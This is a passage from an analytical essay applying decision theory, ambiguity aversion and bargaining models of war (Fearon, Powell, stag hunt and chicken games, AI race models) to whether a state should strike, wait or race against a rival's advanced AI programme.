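| Wait and learn nothing | 15 | 29.7 | 40 |
| Wait, learn *p*, then choose | 13.3 | 25.0 | 35 |

Learning lowers a Bayesian's expected loss from 15 to 13.3. Without learning, a Bayesian strikes once the average *p* exceeds 0.30. If learning is free and complete, striking now is never better than waiting, because the state can still strike after bad news and avoid an attack after good news.

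The maxmin planner's worst case falls from 40 to 35, the same as if it struck at once, so it prefers to strike now if delay does even slight harm. The benefit of learning comes entirely from the chance that *p* turns out to be low, which the maxmin planner ignores. The smooth-model government would strike if it expected to learn nothing, but it prefers to wait for the answer, even if the delay made a later strike almost 2 points worse.

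Information is worth having only if it could change the decision. If *q* might be 0.25, a maxmin government won't strike whatever it learns about *p*, so its worst-case loss stays at 40. If the state can harden, no value of *p* in the range makes a strike the best option. Learning *p* still lowers a Bayesian's expected loss from 14 to 11.2, because it would then harden only if *p* were 0.40.

### When waiting can't be undone either

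During the delay, the rival might achieve the breakthrough, move its work to hidden sites or copy its models to many places. It might also drag out negotiations to gain time to do these things. The option to strike later would then lose some or all of its value.

Suppose the state learns that *p* is 0.40, but a late strike works less well than an early one. The attack and the risk of escalation together do 15 points of harm, so a late strike beats waiting only if it removes more than 37.5 percent of the chance of a breakthrough. A strike today removes 50 percent of it. A rival could therefore make a late strike no longer worthwhile by making its programme moderately harder to hit. Even if delay makes a late strike only 2 points worse, a Bayesian would strike at once when the average *p* exceeds about 0.35.

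An official who argues that the state must act before it is too late is claiming that the option to act will expire before useful evidence arrives. That claim needs separate evidence, because it depends on how fast the rival can disperse or protect its programme. An agency could know a lot about this and little about how close the rival is to a breakthrough, or the reverse.

Climate economists face the same problem of two kinds of irreversibility. Carbon dioxide is hard to remove from the air, which favours cutting emissions early. But Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that a society that builds pollution controls and then learns that the damage is small can't immediately recover the money. Gollier and colleagues report that this makes early precaution a mistake in Kolstad's model. A strike is even harder to undo if the threat turns out to be small.

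### Does the prospect of learning justify acting earlier?

Gollier and colleagues asked whether ordinary expected utility ever supports the precautionary principle when society expects to learn more. In their model, people consume an amount *c*₁ of a possibly toxic good now and *c*₂ later. A fraction δ of the early amount is still harmful in the second period, and each harmful unit does damage *x*, which nobody knows yet. Research produces a result *y* between the two periods. Society chooses *c*₁ to maximise

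*u*(*c*₁) + E_*y* { max over *c*₂ of E[*v*(*c*₂ − *x*(δ*c*₁ + *c*₂)) | *y*] }

where *u* and *v* are the values it puts on consumption in each period. Gollier and colleagues compared two societies with identical beliefs about *x* today, one of which expects more informative research.

Better research has two opposite effects on how much people consume now. It lets them match later consumption to the danger, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to cut consumption now. But it also makes later consumption depend on the news, and prudent people respond to that uncertainty by consuming less now. Prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how strongly people save against an uncertain future, and risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′. Gollier and colleagues proved that the prospect of learning increases early precaution only if *P* is at least 2*A*. This condition is also sufficient if the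 damage can take only two values, if the risk is small, or if *v* belongs to a standard family of functions.

If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, then *P* = (γ + 1)/*c* and *A* = γ/*c*, so the condition requires γ to be at most 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. In one simulation with γ at 0.5, the most informative research cut early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not reverse the pollution. With γ at 2 and reversible pollution, better research raised early consumption. In the logarithmic case, γ = 1, learning has no effect unless irreversibility matters.

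The result gives limited support to acting early against a rival. Many plausible governments would not meet the condition. Those that do have a reason to take the kind of precaution in the model, which they can adjust when the news comes and which leaves more choices open. Limits on chip exports fit that description fairly well, but a strike doesn't. The figures for learning in the running example leave this effect out because the table already measures losses after allowing for the state's attitude to risk.

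### News that widens the range

Waiting has option value only if evidence reduces doubt. When the state starts with a set of priors, a report can increase it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, give a simple example. Someone flips a coin twice, and each flip has an even chance of heads, but nobody knows how the flips are connected. The second might always match the first or always differ from it. Before the first flip, the chance of heads on the second is exactly one half. After seeing the first flip, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, whether it came up heads or tails. This widening of the range, whatever the result, is called *dilation*.

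The statistician Constantinos Goutis explained in a comment on their paper that dilation reveals uncertainty that was already there. The person knew the odds of each flip but almost nothing about how the two flips were related.

A government could easily be in this position. Suppose every analyst puts *p* at 0.20, and there is a 50% chance that the rival's scientists will stop publishing in the next six months. Nobody knows whether silence would mean that the rival is hiding success or that it has nothing to show. If scientists always stop publishing before a breakthrough, then *p* is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40 after silence and zero if publication continues. If they never do, the two figures swap. A government that can't rule out either possibility has a range from 0 to 0.40 for *p*, whether or not publication continues.

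Before the news, with *q* at 0.05, waiting loses 20 and striking loses 25, so a maxmin government waits. After the news, the worst-case loss is 40 from waiting and 35 from striking, so the government strikes regardless of what the rival's scientists did.

This reversal depends on the decision rule. The smooth-model government also switches to a strike if θ is 0.1 and it thinks the two readings equally likely. A government using minimax regret keeps waiting, because its largest regret is 5 for waiting and 15 for a strike. A government using Bewley's rule also keeps waiting, because no option now beats the status quo under every prior. A Bayesian who gives the two readings equal weight still puts *p* at 0.20 and waits.

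### Abandoned plans and refused reports

The maxmin government in this example is *dynamically inconsistent*, meaning that it makes a plan and later prefers to abandon it. If it doesn't foresee the change, it can waste resources. Suppose it plans to wait and monitors the rival's publications, which adds 1 point to its loss. It will strike regardless of what it finds, so its expected loss before the news is 26, compared with 25 if it had struck at once.

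The person who pays a fee and then switches to red in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's urn example has a similar problem. If they could have had the same bet for free, they end up worse off whichever ball is drawn.

A government that foresees its own reversal would refuse the report. A Bayesian would have no reason to refuse it, because I. J. Good proved that free evidence is always worth having before a decision. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) show that this theorem fails for people with imprecise probabilities under the plausible rules for handling those probabilities. Bradley and Steele prefer theories that permit a person to avoid free evidence over theories that require a person to avoid it, as maxmin does in the publication example.

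Al-Najjar and Weinstein think rational people should change their decision rule rather than avoid the evidence. They accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes, because the craving is physical. But someone who has chosen a model of uncertainty can drop it.

In reply, Siniscalchi argues in *Two out of three ain't bad* that a theory can have at most two of three properties in full: allowing any attitude to ambiguity, *consequentialism* (judging a choice only by what can still happen), and dynamic consistency. People who drop consistency can reasonably sacrifice something to commit themselves in advance, and refusing a report is one way to commit. Siniscalchi adds that information would never leave people worse off if they could bind themselves to a plan, since the plan could ignore it.

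Siniscalchi also objects that the information in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example could not improve any plan, so the person loses nothing by refusing it. In a modified version, the announcement has some value, but the person's inability to commit exactly cancels it. Siniscalchi agrees that the losses of people who fail to foresee their own reversals are irrational.

This is a good defence of the theory, but it suits a bettor more than a government. Intelligence agencies collect reports for many purposes, and a minister can't decide to know less about one rival. A government could commit itself in a similar way by deciding in advance which findings would justify an attack and requiring a new argument for anything else.

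The government could also stick to its plan by changing how it learns. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed a rule under which a person updates only those priors that leave the original plan optimal. In the publication example, the government would discard any prior that implied a *p* above 0.30 after the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should respond to facts and not to plans.

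Siniscalchi shares some of this unease. In one example, a person learns that a ball is black or red, but whether they regard the odds as ambiguous still depends on what a yellow ball would have paid. An official who followed the rule would look much like one who ignored intelligence that contradicted existing policy.

### Consistency and its price

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, found a condition under which a maxmin planner never abandons a plan, even while updating every prior by Bayes' rule. The set of priors must be *rectangular*, meaning that for any two priors in the set, it also contains the prior that combines the first's odds for the next piece of news with the second's odds for what follows that news. A planner with such a set can work backwards from the last decision to the first, as a Bayesian can.

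Their own example illustrates the drawback. In the urn with 30 red balls, suppose the chance of black lies between one sixth and one half, and the person will first hear whether the ball is yellow. Making the set of priors rectangular means adding priors in which the chance of red runs from one fifth to five ninths, although the person knows it is one third. The worst-case chance of winning the bet on black or yellow then falls from two thirds to four ninths, while the worst case for the bet on red or yellow stays at one half. The person now prefers to bet on red or yellow, the opposite of the usual choice in Ellsberg's experiment.

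The same repair has an alarming result in the publication example. The rectangular set must include a prior under which *p* is 0.40 after either silence or continued publication, and therefore 0.40 today, although every analyst puts it at 0.20. A maxmin government then becomes consistent by striking immediately, only because an ambiguous report is due in six months.

Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency may be inappropriate in cases like the urn, but defend it where people form beliefs one step at a time, as in much of finance and macroeconomics. The right set of beliefs also depends on the order in which news will arrive. A state that expects satellite images before a defector's account may need a different set from one that expects the defector's account first. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice can't be restricted to the sequences of news for which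 it works.

Other rules face related limits. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that the smooth model needs a similar condition to be both consequentialist and dynamically consistent. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that the standard way of working backwards through time requires ambiguity aversion to stay constant as a person's prospects improve, which rules out the declining aversion that encourages early prevention in Berger's model. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* argues, in reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that many of their key arguments do not apply to several of the newer ambiguity models.

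For this decision, the criticism is most damaging to maxmin, which can recommend war because of news whose meaning nobody knows. That makes it a poor guide to when to stop waiting.

### Which evidence would narrow the range

In the publication example, the analysts don't know whether silence is a good or a bad sign. In the simplest case that Wasserman and Seidenfeld analyse, with two candidate distributions, dilation can't occur if the news makes the event more likely under both or less likely under both. If the analysts could establish that silence is a bad sign, *p* would lie between 0.20 and 0.40 after silence and between 0 and 0.20 after continued publication, so the government would learn something either way.

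Knowing which way a report points doesn't guarantee a narrower range. Suppose a report is three times as likely if the rival is heading for a breakthrough as if it is not. Updating each end of the original range of 0.02 to 0.40 gives 0.06 to 0.67, which is wider than before. A report that is three times as likely if the rival is *not* heading for a breakthrough gives 0.007 to 0.18. If the government can't tell which kind of report it has, its range becomes 0.007 to 0.67.

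Because the range starts low, evidence against a coming breakthrough can bring the priors into agreement much more easily than evidence for one. With *q* at 0.05, the threshold between waiting and a strike is 0.30. Evidence only 1.6 times as likely without a coming breakthrough as with one would bring the whole range below that threshold. To lift the whole range above it, evidence would have to be 21 times as likely with a coming breakthrough as without one, so a government that attacks only when all its priors favor a strike would need very strong evidence.

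Some evidence about a rival's AI has a reasonably clear direction:

- **Computing power.** A reliable count of the rival's advanced chips limits the size and number of its training runs, unless a new method makes chips much more productive.
- **Released models.** Published weights put a floor under the rival's ability but no ceiling on it.
- **Dependence on copying.** Continued distillation of American models suggests that the rival won't get there first, though it might follow closely.
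- **Progress at home.** How much AI speeds up research in the state's own laboratories bears on whether transformative AI is near for anyone, though not directly on the rival.

Other evidence is easy to collect but hard to use. The rival's silence, tighter security or recall of scientists from abroad could each be a sign of success, failure or ordinary caution. More benchmark comparisons and forecasts would add little to those the state already has. Information about the rival's intentions can matter a great deal, but it mostly concerns the damage a breakthrough would do, or *q*, rather than *p*.

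Agencies could make such signs more useful by writing down, before any appear, how likely each would be with and without a coming breakthrough. They could also check those estimates against how their own country's laboratories behaved before major releases. An agency that makes its estimates only after the rival has gone quiet will be tempted to choose the reading that fits its existing view.

Bayesians often answer worries about arbitrary priors by pointing out that opinions converge as evidence accumulates. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, recall the objection that the short run is often of greater interest. A state with a year or two to decide may get only a handful of informative reports about its rival, and its analysts may still disagree when it can no longer strike.

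## When the rival is also deciding

So far the rival has made no choices. Its programme succeeds with chance *p*, and it escalates after a strike with chance *q*. A real rival could expect a strike and hide its programme, speed it up, offer a deal or attack first. The state is then unsure about the rival's decisions as well as its technology, and the rival is unsure about the state's.

### Fighting over a future peace

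War is costly, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that reflects those odds. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave one reason they might still fight, called the *commitment problem*. A rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future power, so a declining state may not trust any settlement to last.

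In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, and each values a payoff one period later at δ times its value today. The rising state would win a war with chance *w*₁ now and *w*₂ from the next period on. The winner keeps everything for good, and war costs the declining state *c*. If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(1 − *w*₁)/(1 − δ) − *c*

If it keeps the peace, the most it can get today is the whole 1. From the next period, the rising state will demand *w*₂ + *c*(1 − δ), the largest share it can take without provoking a war. Peace is therefore worth at most

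1 + δ[1 − *w*₂ − *c*(1 − δ)]/(1 − δ)

and war is better when δ*w*₂ − *w*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)². The left side is roughly the declining state's loss of power, and the right side is its cost of war.

A fixed cost hardly matters to a patient state with an endless future at stake. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead lets war destroy a fraction *d* of whatever the states are fighting over. Suppose the rival's chance of winning is about to rise from *w* to *w* + *s*. If a patient declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*) of the total. If it waits, it must concede (*w* + *s*)(1 − *d*), which is what the rival could then expect from a war, and it keeps the rest. War is better when

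*s*(1 − *d*) > *d*

If war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, fighting is the better choice when the shift exceeds 11 percentage points. If war would destroy a fifth, the shift has to exceed 25 points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because a chance of winning can't rise by more than 100 points. That limit is a strong reason for restraint between nuclear powers.

Powell stresses that the shift has to be fast as well as large. Ordinary economic growth rarely changes the balance of power that quickly. A breakthrough might, if AI then sped up its own improvement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and argues that the commitment problem contributes to a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops it.

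A declining state may attack because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. In the model, this can happen even though the two sides agree about the balance of power and know each other's aims. The rising state might even want to give away some sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. European powers that gained territory sometimes allowed their neighbours compensating gains for this reason.

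Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. This problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doubts that it alone caused the war, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

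### When the shift in power is uncertain

These models assume that both sides know the shift is coming. A state that only suspects a breakthrough is coming should compare what war would destroy with the *expected* shift. If a breakthrough would raise the rival's chance of winning by *s* and has chance *p*, the condition becomes *ps*(1 − *d*) > *d*. If *s* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.15, the best estimate, war is worthwhile only if it would destroy less than 7 percent of the stakes. If *p* is 0.40, the top of the plausible range, the limit is about 17 percent.

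A maxmin government that thought war would destroy 10 percent would therefore fight, while a Bayesian with the same best estimates would not. As in the running example, the result can reverse if the government is also uncertain about the war. Suppose each side would win today with chance 0.5 and war might destroy between 10 and 30 percent. The government's worst-case share is then 0.35 if it fights and 0.37 if it keeps the peace, so it keeps the peace.

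In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models where states know the future shifts. For example, if only half of past sudden gains lasted, the expected shift is half the size of the one analysts observe today. By Stanford's count, the lead in AI has already changed several times, so a single impressive AI model is weak evidence of a permanent shift.

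*Peaceful Uncertainty* also finds support for its model in data on power shifts and wars between states. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* uses forecasts of power instead of observed power and finds that states expected to grow stronger are attacked more often. The two findings are compatible, because a state can react to a shift it expects and still be less alarmed than it would be if the shift were certain.

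Bas and Schub (2016) argue in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* that states are on average more cautious when the outcome of a war is less certain, though other scholars expect uncertainty to cause miscalculation.

#### Attacking a state that is not arming

The rival also decides whether to seek the breakthrough. *When do power shifts lead to war?* argues that if others could see this decision perfectly, there would always be peace. A state would not make a large military investment, because it would know that doing so would provoke an attack. If it might escape detection, it could be tempted to invest in secret and present its rivals with a finished capability. Its rivals know this and may attack without clear evidence that it is arming.

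Surprisingly, the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit a state that isn't arming. A simple game with numbers from the running example shows why. Suppose the rival secretly chooses whether to build transformative AI, and would succeed unless stopped. It wants to build only if the state will hold back. A strike lowers the state's payoff by 15, counting escalation at the best estimate of *q*. If the rival is building, the strike prevents a loss of 100 with probability *e*.

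In the only stable outcome of this game, neither side is predictable. If the rival always built, the state would always strike, and the rival would stop building. If the state always struck, the rival would never build, and the strikes would be pointless. The state is willing either to strike or to hold back only if the chance that the rival is building is 15/(100*e*), where *e* is the probability that a strike works. If a strike works half the time, that chance is 0.30, so 70 percent of strikes hit a rival that is not building. If a strike works 90 percent of the time, the chance is 0.17, and the share of such strikes rises to 83 percent.

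A more effective weapon deters more rivals from building transformative AI, but the state still has to strike sometimes to keep deterring them. An official who argues for a strike because it would probably work should therefore be less confident that the rival is building transformative AI at all. This applies only if the rival expects a strike and wants to avoid one. A rival that thinks transformative AI is worth almost any risk would build it regardless.

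Transparency would make such strikes less likely, but no government can easily prove that it has no secret AI programme.

#### When no settlement is safe

In *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, Taylor (2024) studies a different kind of uncertainty. A government offers a rebel group a share of the country's resources. Then a random shock makes the rebels stronger or weaker, and both sides see it. Either side can reject the division and fight for all the resources, although war destroys some of them.

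A division guarantees peace only if it satisfies the government when the rebels turn out as weak as possible, and the rebels when they turn out as strong as possible. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, the two sides' minimum demands fit within the total only if the range of the rebels' possible chances of winning is no wider than *d*/(1 − *d*), the same limit as in Powell's condition. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, for example, the range can be at most 25 percentage points. With a wider range, no division satisfies both sides in every case, even if they are equally strong on average.

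In Taylor's model, the government guarantees peace when uncertainty is low, and it offers the rebels more as uncertainty grows. Past a critical level, it prefers to risk war even when it could guarantee peace. It then offers less as uncertainty grows, which makes war more likely and leaves the two sides together worse off.

Uncertainty therefore reduces the danger in *Peaceful Uncertainty* and increases it in Taylor's model. Much of the difference seems to come from whether the two sides can bargain again. In Powell's model the states make a new division after power shifts, so a shock that is equally likely to help either side gives neither a reason to attack beforehand. In Taylor's model they must accept the old division or fight. Two governments that agreed now on how to share AI's benefits, with no way to revise the terms later, would be in the more dangerous position. An agreement with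 regular reviews might last longer, though the commitment problem would remain if one side expected to be much stronger at the next review.

### Two games against an unpredictable rival

In all these models, each side works out the other's behaviour from the other's interests. A government may doubt that it can do this, perhaps because it is unsure how much the rival fears an attack or who in the rival's government will decide. Suppose it can say only that the chance *r* of a hostile move is between 0.1 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.35.

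The table gives the state's payoffs in two games. Unlike the losses in the running example, higher numbers are better.

| Game | Both keep the peace | Only the rival attacks | Only the state attacks | Both attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

In the *stag hunt*, the best outcome for each side is mutual peace, and the worst is being attacked while keeping the peace. In *chicken*, each side does best by attacking a peaceful rival, but the worst outcome for both is that both attack. The payoff from keeping the peace is 4 − 4*r* in the stag hunt and 3 − 2*r* in chicken. The payoff from attacking is 3 − 2*r* in the stag hunt and 4 − 4*r* in chicken.

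| Game and choice | Payoff at the mean, *r* = 0.35 | Worst case, *r* = 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stag hunt, peace | **2.6** | 1.6 |
| Stag hunt, attack | 2.3 | **1.8** |
| Chicken, peace | 2.3 | **1.8** |
| Chicken, attack | **2.6** | 1.6 |

In the stag hunt, a Bayesian government keeps the peace and a maxmin government attacks. In chicken, their choices are reversed. The range for *r* is the same in both games, and a hostile rival is bad for the state whether or not the state attacks. But in the stag hunt hostility does more harm to a state that holds back, while in chicken it does more harm to a state that attacks. Ambiguity aversion makes a government avoid whichever choice loses more if the rival is hostile.

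A moderately cautious government makes the same choice as the Bayesian in both games. The two choices are equally good when *r* is 0.5, so a government using alpha-maxmin chooses differently only if it puts more than 80 percent of the weight on the worst case. Minimax regret also leads to the same choice as the Bayesian's in both games. In the stag hunt, the largest regret is 0.2 from keeping the peace and 0.8 from attacking.

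If the rival is also averse to ambiguity, both sides attack in the stag hunt and both hold back in chicken. In the stag hunt, each side attacks because it can't rule out an attack by the other, so both fears prove correct and each side gets 1 when both could have had 4. In chicken, each side gets 3. That restraint is less secure because doubt helps to sustain it, and a state that became sure of its rival's caution would do better to attack.

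#### The general result, and the evidence for it

A game has *strategic complements* if a hostile move by one side makes a hostile move more attractive to the other, as in the stag hunt. It has *strategic substitutes* if a hostile move by one side makes a hostile move less attractive to the other, as in chicken. Eichberger and Kelsey, in *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, show that ambiguity about what others will do has opposite effects in the two kinds of game. According to the summary in *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues, 2022), more ambiguity leaves players better off in games with strategic substitutes and worse off in games with strategic complements.

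This result assumes that people respond to ambiguity pessimistically. Eichberger and Kelsey (2006), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, also allow for optimists, who give extra weight to the best case. If an optimistic government acted as though *r* were 0.1, it would keep the peace in the stag hunt and attack in chicken, the reverse of the pessimist's choices. This is why a leader who is confident that the rival will always back down is dangerous in chicken.

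Ambiguity can also build up as each side thinks about the other. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) studies players who each receive an imprecise private signal about the situation and choose whether to invest. Even a player who knows the others' strategies doesn't know what signals they received, so their actions are ambiguous too. When investing pays only if others do the same, ambiguity about their actions amplifies ambiguity about the situation. In one example, the only stable outcome is that nobody invests.

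The same thing can happen in the stag hunt above. Suppose the chance that the rival is determined to attack is between 0.1 and 0.3. Even the worst case is well below 0.5, so a maxmin government would keep the peace. But a peaceful rival has its own intelligence agencies, and the government can't see what they are reporting. Suppose there is up to a 0.4 chance that they raise a false alarm and push the rival into attacking. The worst-case chance of an attack is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, so the government attacks, though it has learned nothing new about the rival's intentions.

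The experimental evidence is mixed. Brañas-Garza and colleagues gave 1,500 people in Spain a decision based on climate change. Participants were in groups of five whose money a thief might steal, and each group could reduce the danger by paying enough into a common fund. Some participants knew the odds and others knew only a range. The maxmin model predicted higher contributions under ambiguity, but ambiguity had no effect.

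The sample was large, so the study probably did not simply miss an effect. But the ambiguity concerned the thief and the cost of protection, and the instructions did not draw attention to it. In experiments by Kelsey and le Roux that Brañas-Garza and colleagues review, doubt about other players' choices had more influence than ambiguity in individual decisions, and its effects were opposite in the two kinds of game. The theory therefore has some support when a rival is the source of the ambiguity, though none of these experiments shows how national leaders behave.

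### Which game a strike belongs to

In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) work out when each game applies. In their model, two sides share a territory, and each can leave the division alone or seize more. If only one side seizes more, the other must concede or fight. If both do, they fight, because neither can back down.

If conflict would be very damaging, this is a game of strategic substitutes. A side will concede if the other has already moved, but two moves mean war, so each side gains from moving only if the other is likely to hold back. Baliga and Sjöström think this fits the Cold War, which some describe as a series of games of chicken. If conflict would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, the game has strategic complements, provided that each extra piece of territory is worth less than the last. Losing ground then hurts more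 than gaining it helps, so each side has more reason to move if it fears the other will.

A contest between nuclear powers over AI would seem to be a game of chicken, because war would do enormous harm. If the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, it also can't be divided, and Baliga and Sjöström find that an indivisible prize produces strategic substitutes, as chicken does. Ambiguity about the rival would then favour restraint.

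However, they assume that a side that holds back can always concede and avoid a war. They note that if the players feared surprise attacks that led automatically to conflict, high costs and a large first-mover advantage could together produce strategic complements. A sabotage campaign could come close to this, because a state that disables its rival's datacentres first might leave the rival unable to respond in kind, and the rival gets no chance to concede beforehand.

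The effect of ambiguity therefore depends on the kind of action. An open threat to restrict chips or close a trade route leaves the other side time to give way, which makes it more like chicken. Covert sabotage that works only for whoever moves first is closer to a stag hunt, where ambiguity about the rival's plans favours moving first. Powell describes a first-move advantage as another commitment problem. If attacking first raises each side's chance of winning by *f* and being attacked lowers it by *f*, no peaceful division is stable when 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*. With *d* at 0.2, that happens once *f* exceeds 12.5 percentage points.

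Fearon doubts that a pure stag hunt would lead to war, because two states could simply tell each other that they prefer peace. But in the game above, a state that intends to attack would say the same, because it gets 3 if the rival believes it and only 1 if the rival attacks too. Fearon describes a related difficulty in 1914. When Russia warned that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. To be convincing, a signal must involve a sacrifice that an insincere state would not make.

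Hardening may also change the game. Baliga and Sjöström consider defences that reduce the harm one side would suffer in a war, such as protection against missiles. The protected side looks more willing to fight, which frightens its opponent, but it is also less likely to concede, which discourages the opponent from acting aggressively. In chicken both effects make the opponent more cautious, but in a stag hunt the fear could provoke an attack. Preparations that only reduce the damage of a rival's breakthrough, such as protecting hospitals from cyberattack, should cause less alarm, because they make the state less desperate to prevent the breakthrough.

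Baliga and Sjöström also find that as a rising power grows stronger, it becomes more aggressive and the established power becomes more cautious. If the established power is much stronger at first, a small gain by the rising power makes conflict more likely, but a large enough gain makes it less likely. For an established power worried about a rival's AI, this suggests that the most dangerous period is while the rival is catching up.

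### Third parties that nobody has counted

Two-player games leave out third parties. A strike on one country's AI programme could provoke its allies, or expose the attacker to a state that was not previously involved. Another country or a company might also be close to a breakthrough without anyone knowing. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, asks how reliable an argument for striking can be if the list of players may be incomplete.

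The setting is the "Dark Forest", an idea from Liu Cixin's science fiction in which any civilisation that detects another should destroy it at once. Dam considers an agent that has found another and can attack it, collaborate with it, or do neither. The agent wants only to survive as long as possible. Unobserved agents might attack it, destroy the agent it has found, or help it survive, and they may react to what it does. Dam found that ten of 16 earlier treatments of this choice assumed a known set of players.

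A strike is most favourable against a known aggressor that is certain to attack in every step after the first. Suppose the agent has a 0.9 chance of surviving a step in which it is not attacked, an attack has a 0.99 chance of destroying it, and its own strike has a 0.9 chance of destroying the aggressor. Over three steps, the agent is present at the start of 2.63 steps on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking is better by 0.722 steps if no unseen party acts.

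An unseen party could reverse this by destroying the aggressor before it attacks, then protecting an agent that held back and attacking one that struck. At the extreme, holding back is better by almost 0.9 steps. If *u* is the chance that some unseen party acts, striking is sure to remain the better choice only if 0.722(1 − *u*) is at least 0.9*u*, which requires *u* to be at most 0.445. If *u* is higher, at least one belief about what the unseen parties would do favours holding back. The agent does not have to hold that belief, but the aggressor's behaviour alone no longer justifies a strike.

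| Later steps considered | Threshold for *u* | Threshold if unseen parties never help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The threshold falls steeply over long horizons because an unseen helper could protect the agent for a very long time. A state that looks far ahead would therefore need to be almost certain that no one else will get involved. But the table's last column shows that if unseen parties can only do harm, the threshold stays just under one half at every horizon. It also seems unlikely that an unseen helper would protect the agent perfectly for 200 steps.

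The threshold also depends on how soon unseen parties can react. If they can't react until the fifth of six later steps, it rises from 0.398 to 0.768. A government planning a short, covert operation might claim that others would be this slow to react, but it would have to know how quickly they would find out.

Dam's result applies to every option, so it is not a general argument for restraint. In one example, a strike reveals the attacker to a weak enemy, which then attacks it. That second attack makes a stronger enemy look elsewhere, and the original attacker survives longer than if it had done nothing. Unseen parties weaken any confident argument that considers only two players, including an argument for waiting.

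The same test applies to the running example, where waiting beats a strike by 7.5 points at the best estimates. Under the combination least favourable to waiting, with *p* at 0.40 and *q* at 0.02, a strike beats waiting by 8 points. Waiting therefore remains better as long as the government gives its best estimates at least 52 percent of the weight, wherever in the plausible ranges it puts the rest. This calculation covers only the doubts in the table, which do not include how a third party might react.

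### Racing instead of striking

A state that fears a rival's breakthrough can also try to reach it first. This avoids an attack, but it may frighten the rival and encourage both sides to neglect safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice for artificial superintelligence, with two states that each choose to race or to pause. The team argues that whether racing is in a state's interest depends on how bad losing control of the AI would be, while critics of a pause say it always is.

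A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the superintelligence is uncontrolled, both states lose *C*. The winner has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but by less when technological uncertainty, σ, is high, because neither a lead nor extra speed then guarantees success.

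The next table applies the team's formulas to two equally capable states.

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pausing is better if the rival pauses when *C* exceeds | Pausing is better even if the rival races when *C* exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one. In between, each wants to pause only if the other does, so the game is a stag hunt. Doubling σ or reducing the winner's advantage lowers both thresholds, so Roussel and colleagues conclude that technological uncertainty makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions.

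The states in this model know σ, however, so the result concerns risk and not ambiguity. Ambiguity about whether the rival will pause has the opposite effect. Suppose *C* is 3, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1, and let *r* now be the chance that the rival races. If *r* is at its mean of 0.35, pausing is worth 0.26 and racing 0.20. If *r* is at its worst case of 0.60, pausing is worth 0.09 and racing 0.12. A Bayesian government therefore pauses and a maxmin government races, although both rivals would prefer a mutual pause. If σ were 0.2, both kinds of government would pause whatever they thought of the rival, because *C* would be above the higher threshold.

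The temptation to race also depends on the size of the lead, and is strongest when the two states are close. If one is well ahead, it may find it safe to pause, but the follower may see a chance to overtake and keep going. Many published comparisons put the United States and China close together, so the model gives little reason to expect either to pause unless it can check that the other has stopped too.

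Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see *C* as high, citing public polls, open letters from researchers and the founding of AI safety institutes. Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe. Their evidence shows growing concern, but we can't tell from it whether any government would put *C* above 1.6, which means judging a loss of control more than one and a half times as bad as a safe win is good.

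The model also assumes a single decision and exactly two players. The team expects that pausing would be harder with more players and easier if each state were less sure of its relative position, but it did not model either change. The states in the model cannot attack each other. If they could, a state that paused would have to worry about the rival's sabotage as well as its speed, and a state that raced to avoid a strike might provoke one.

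## Proposals for preventing or surviving a rival's AI breakthrough

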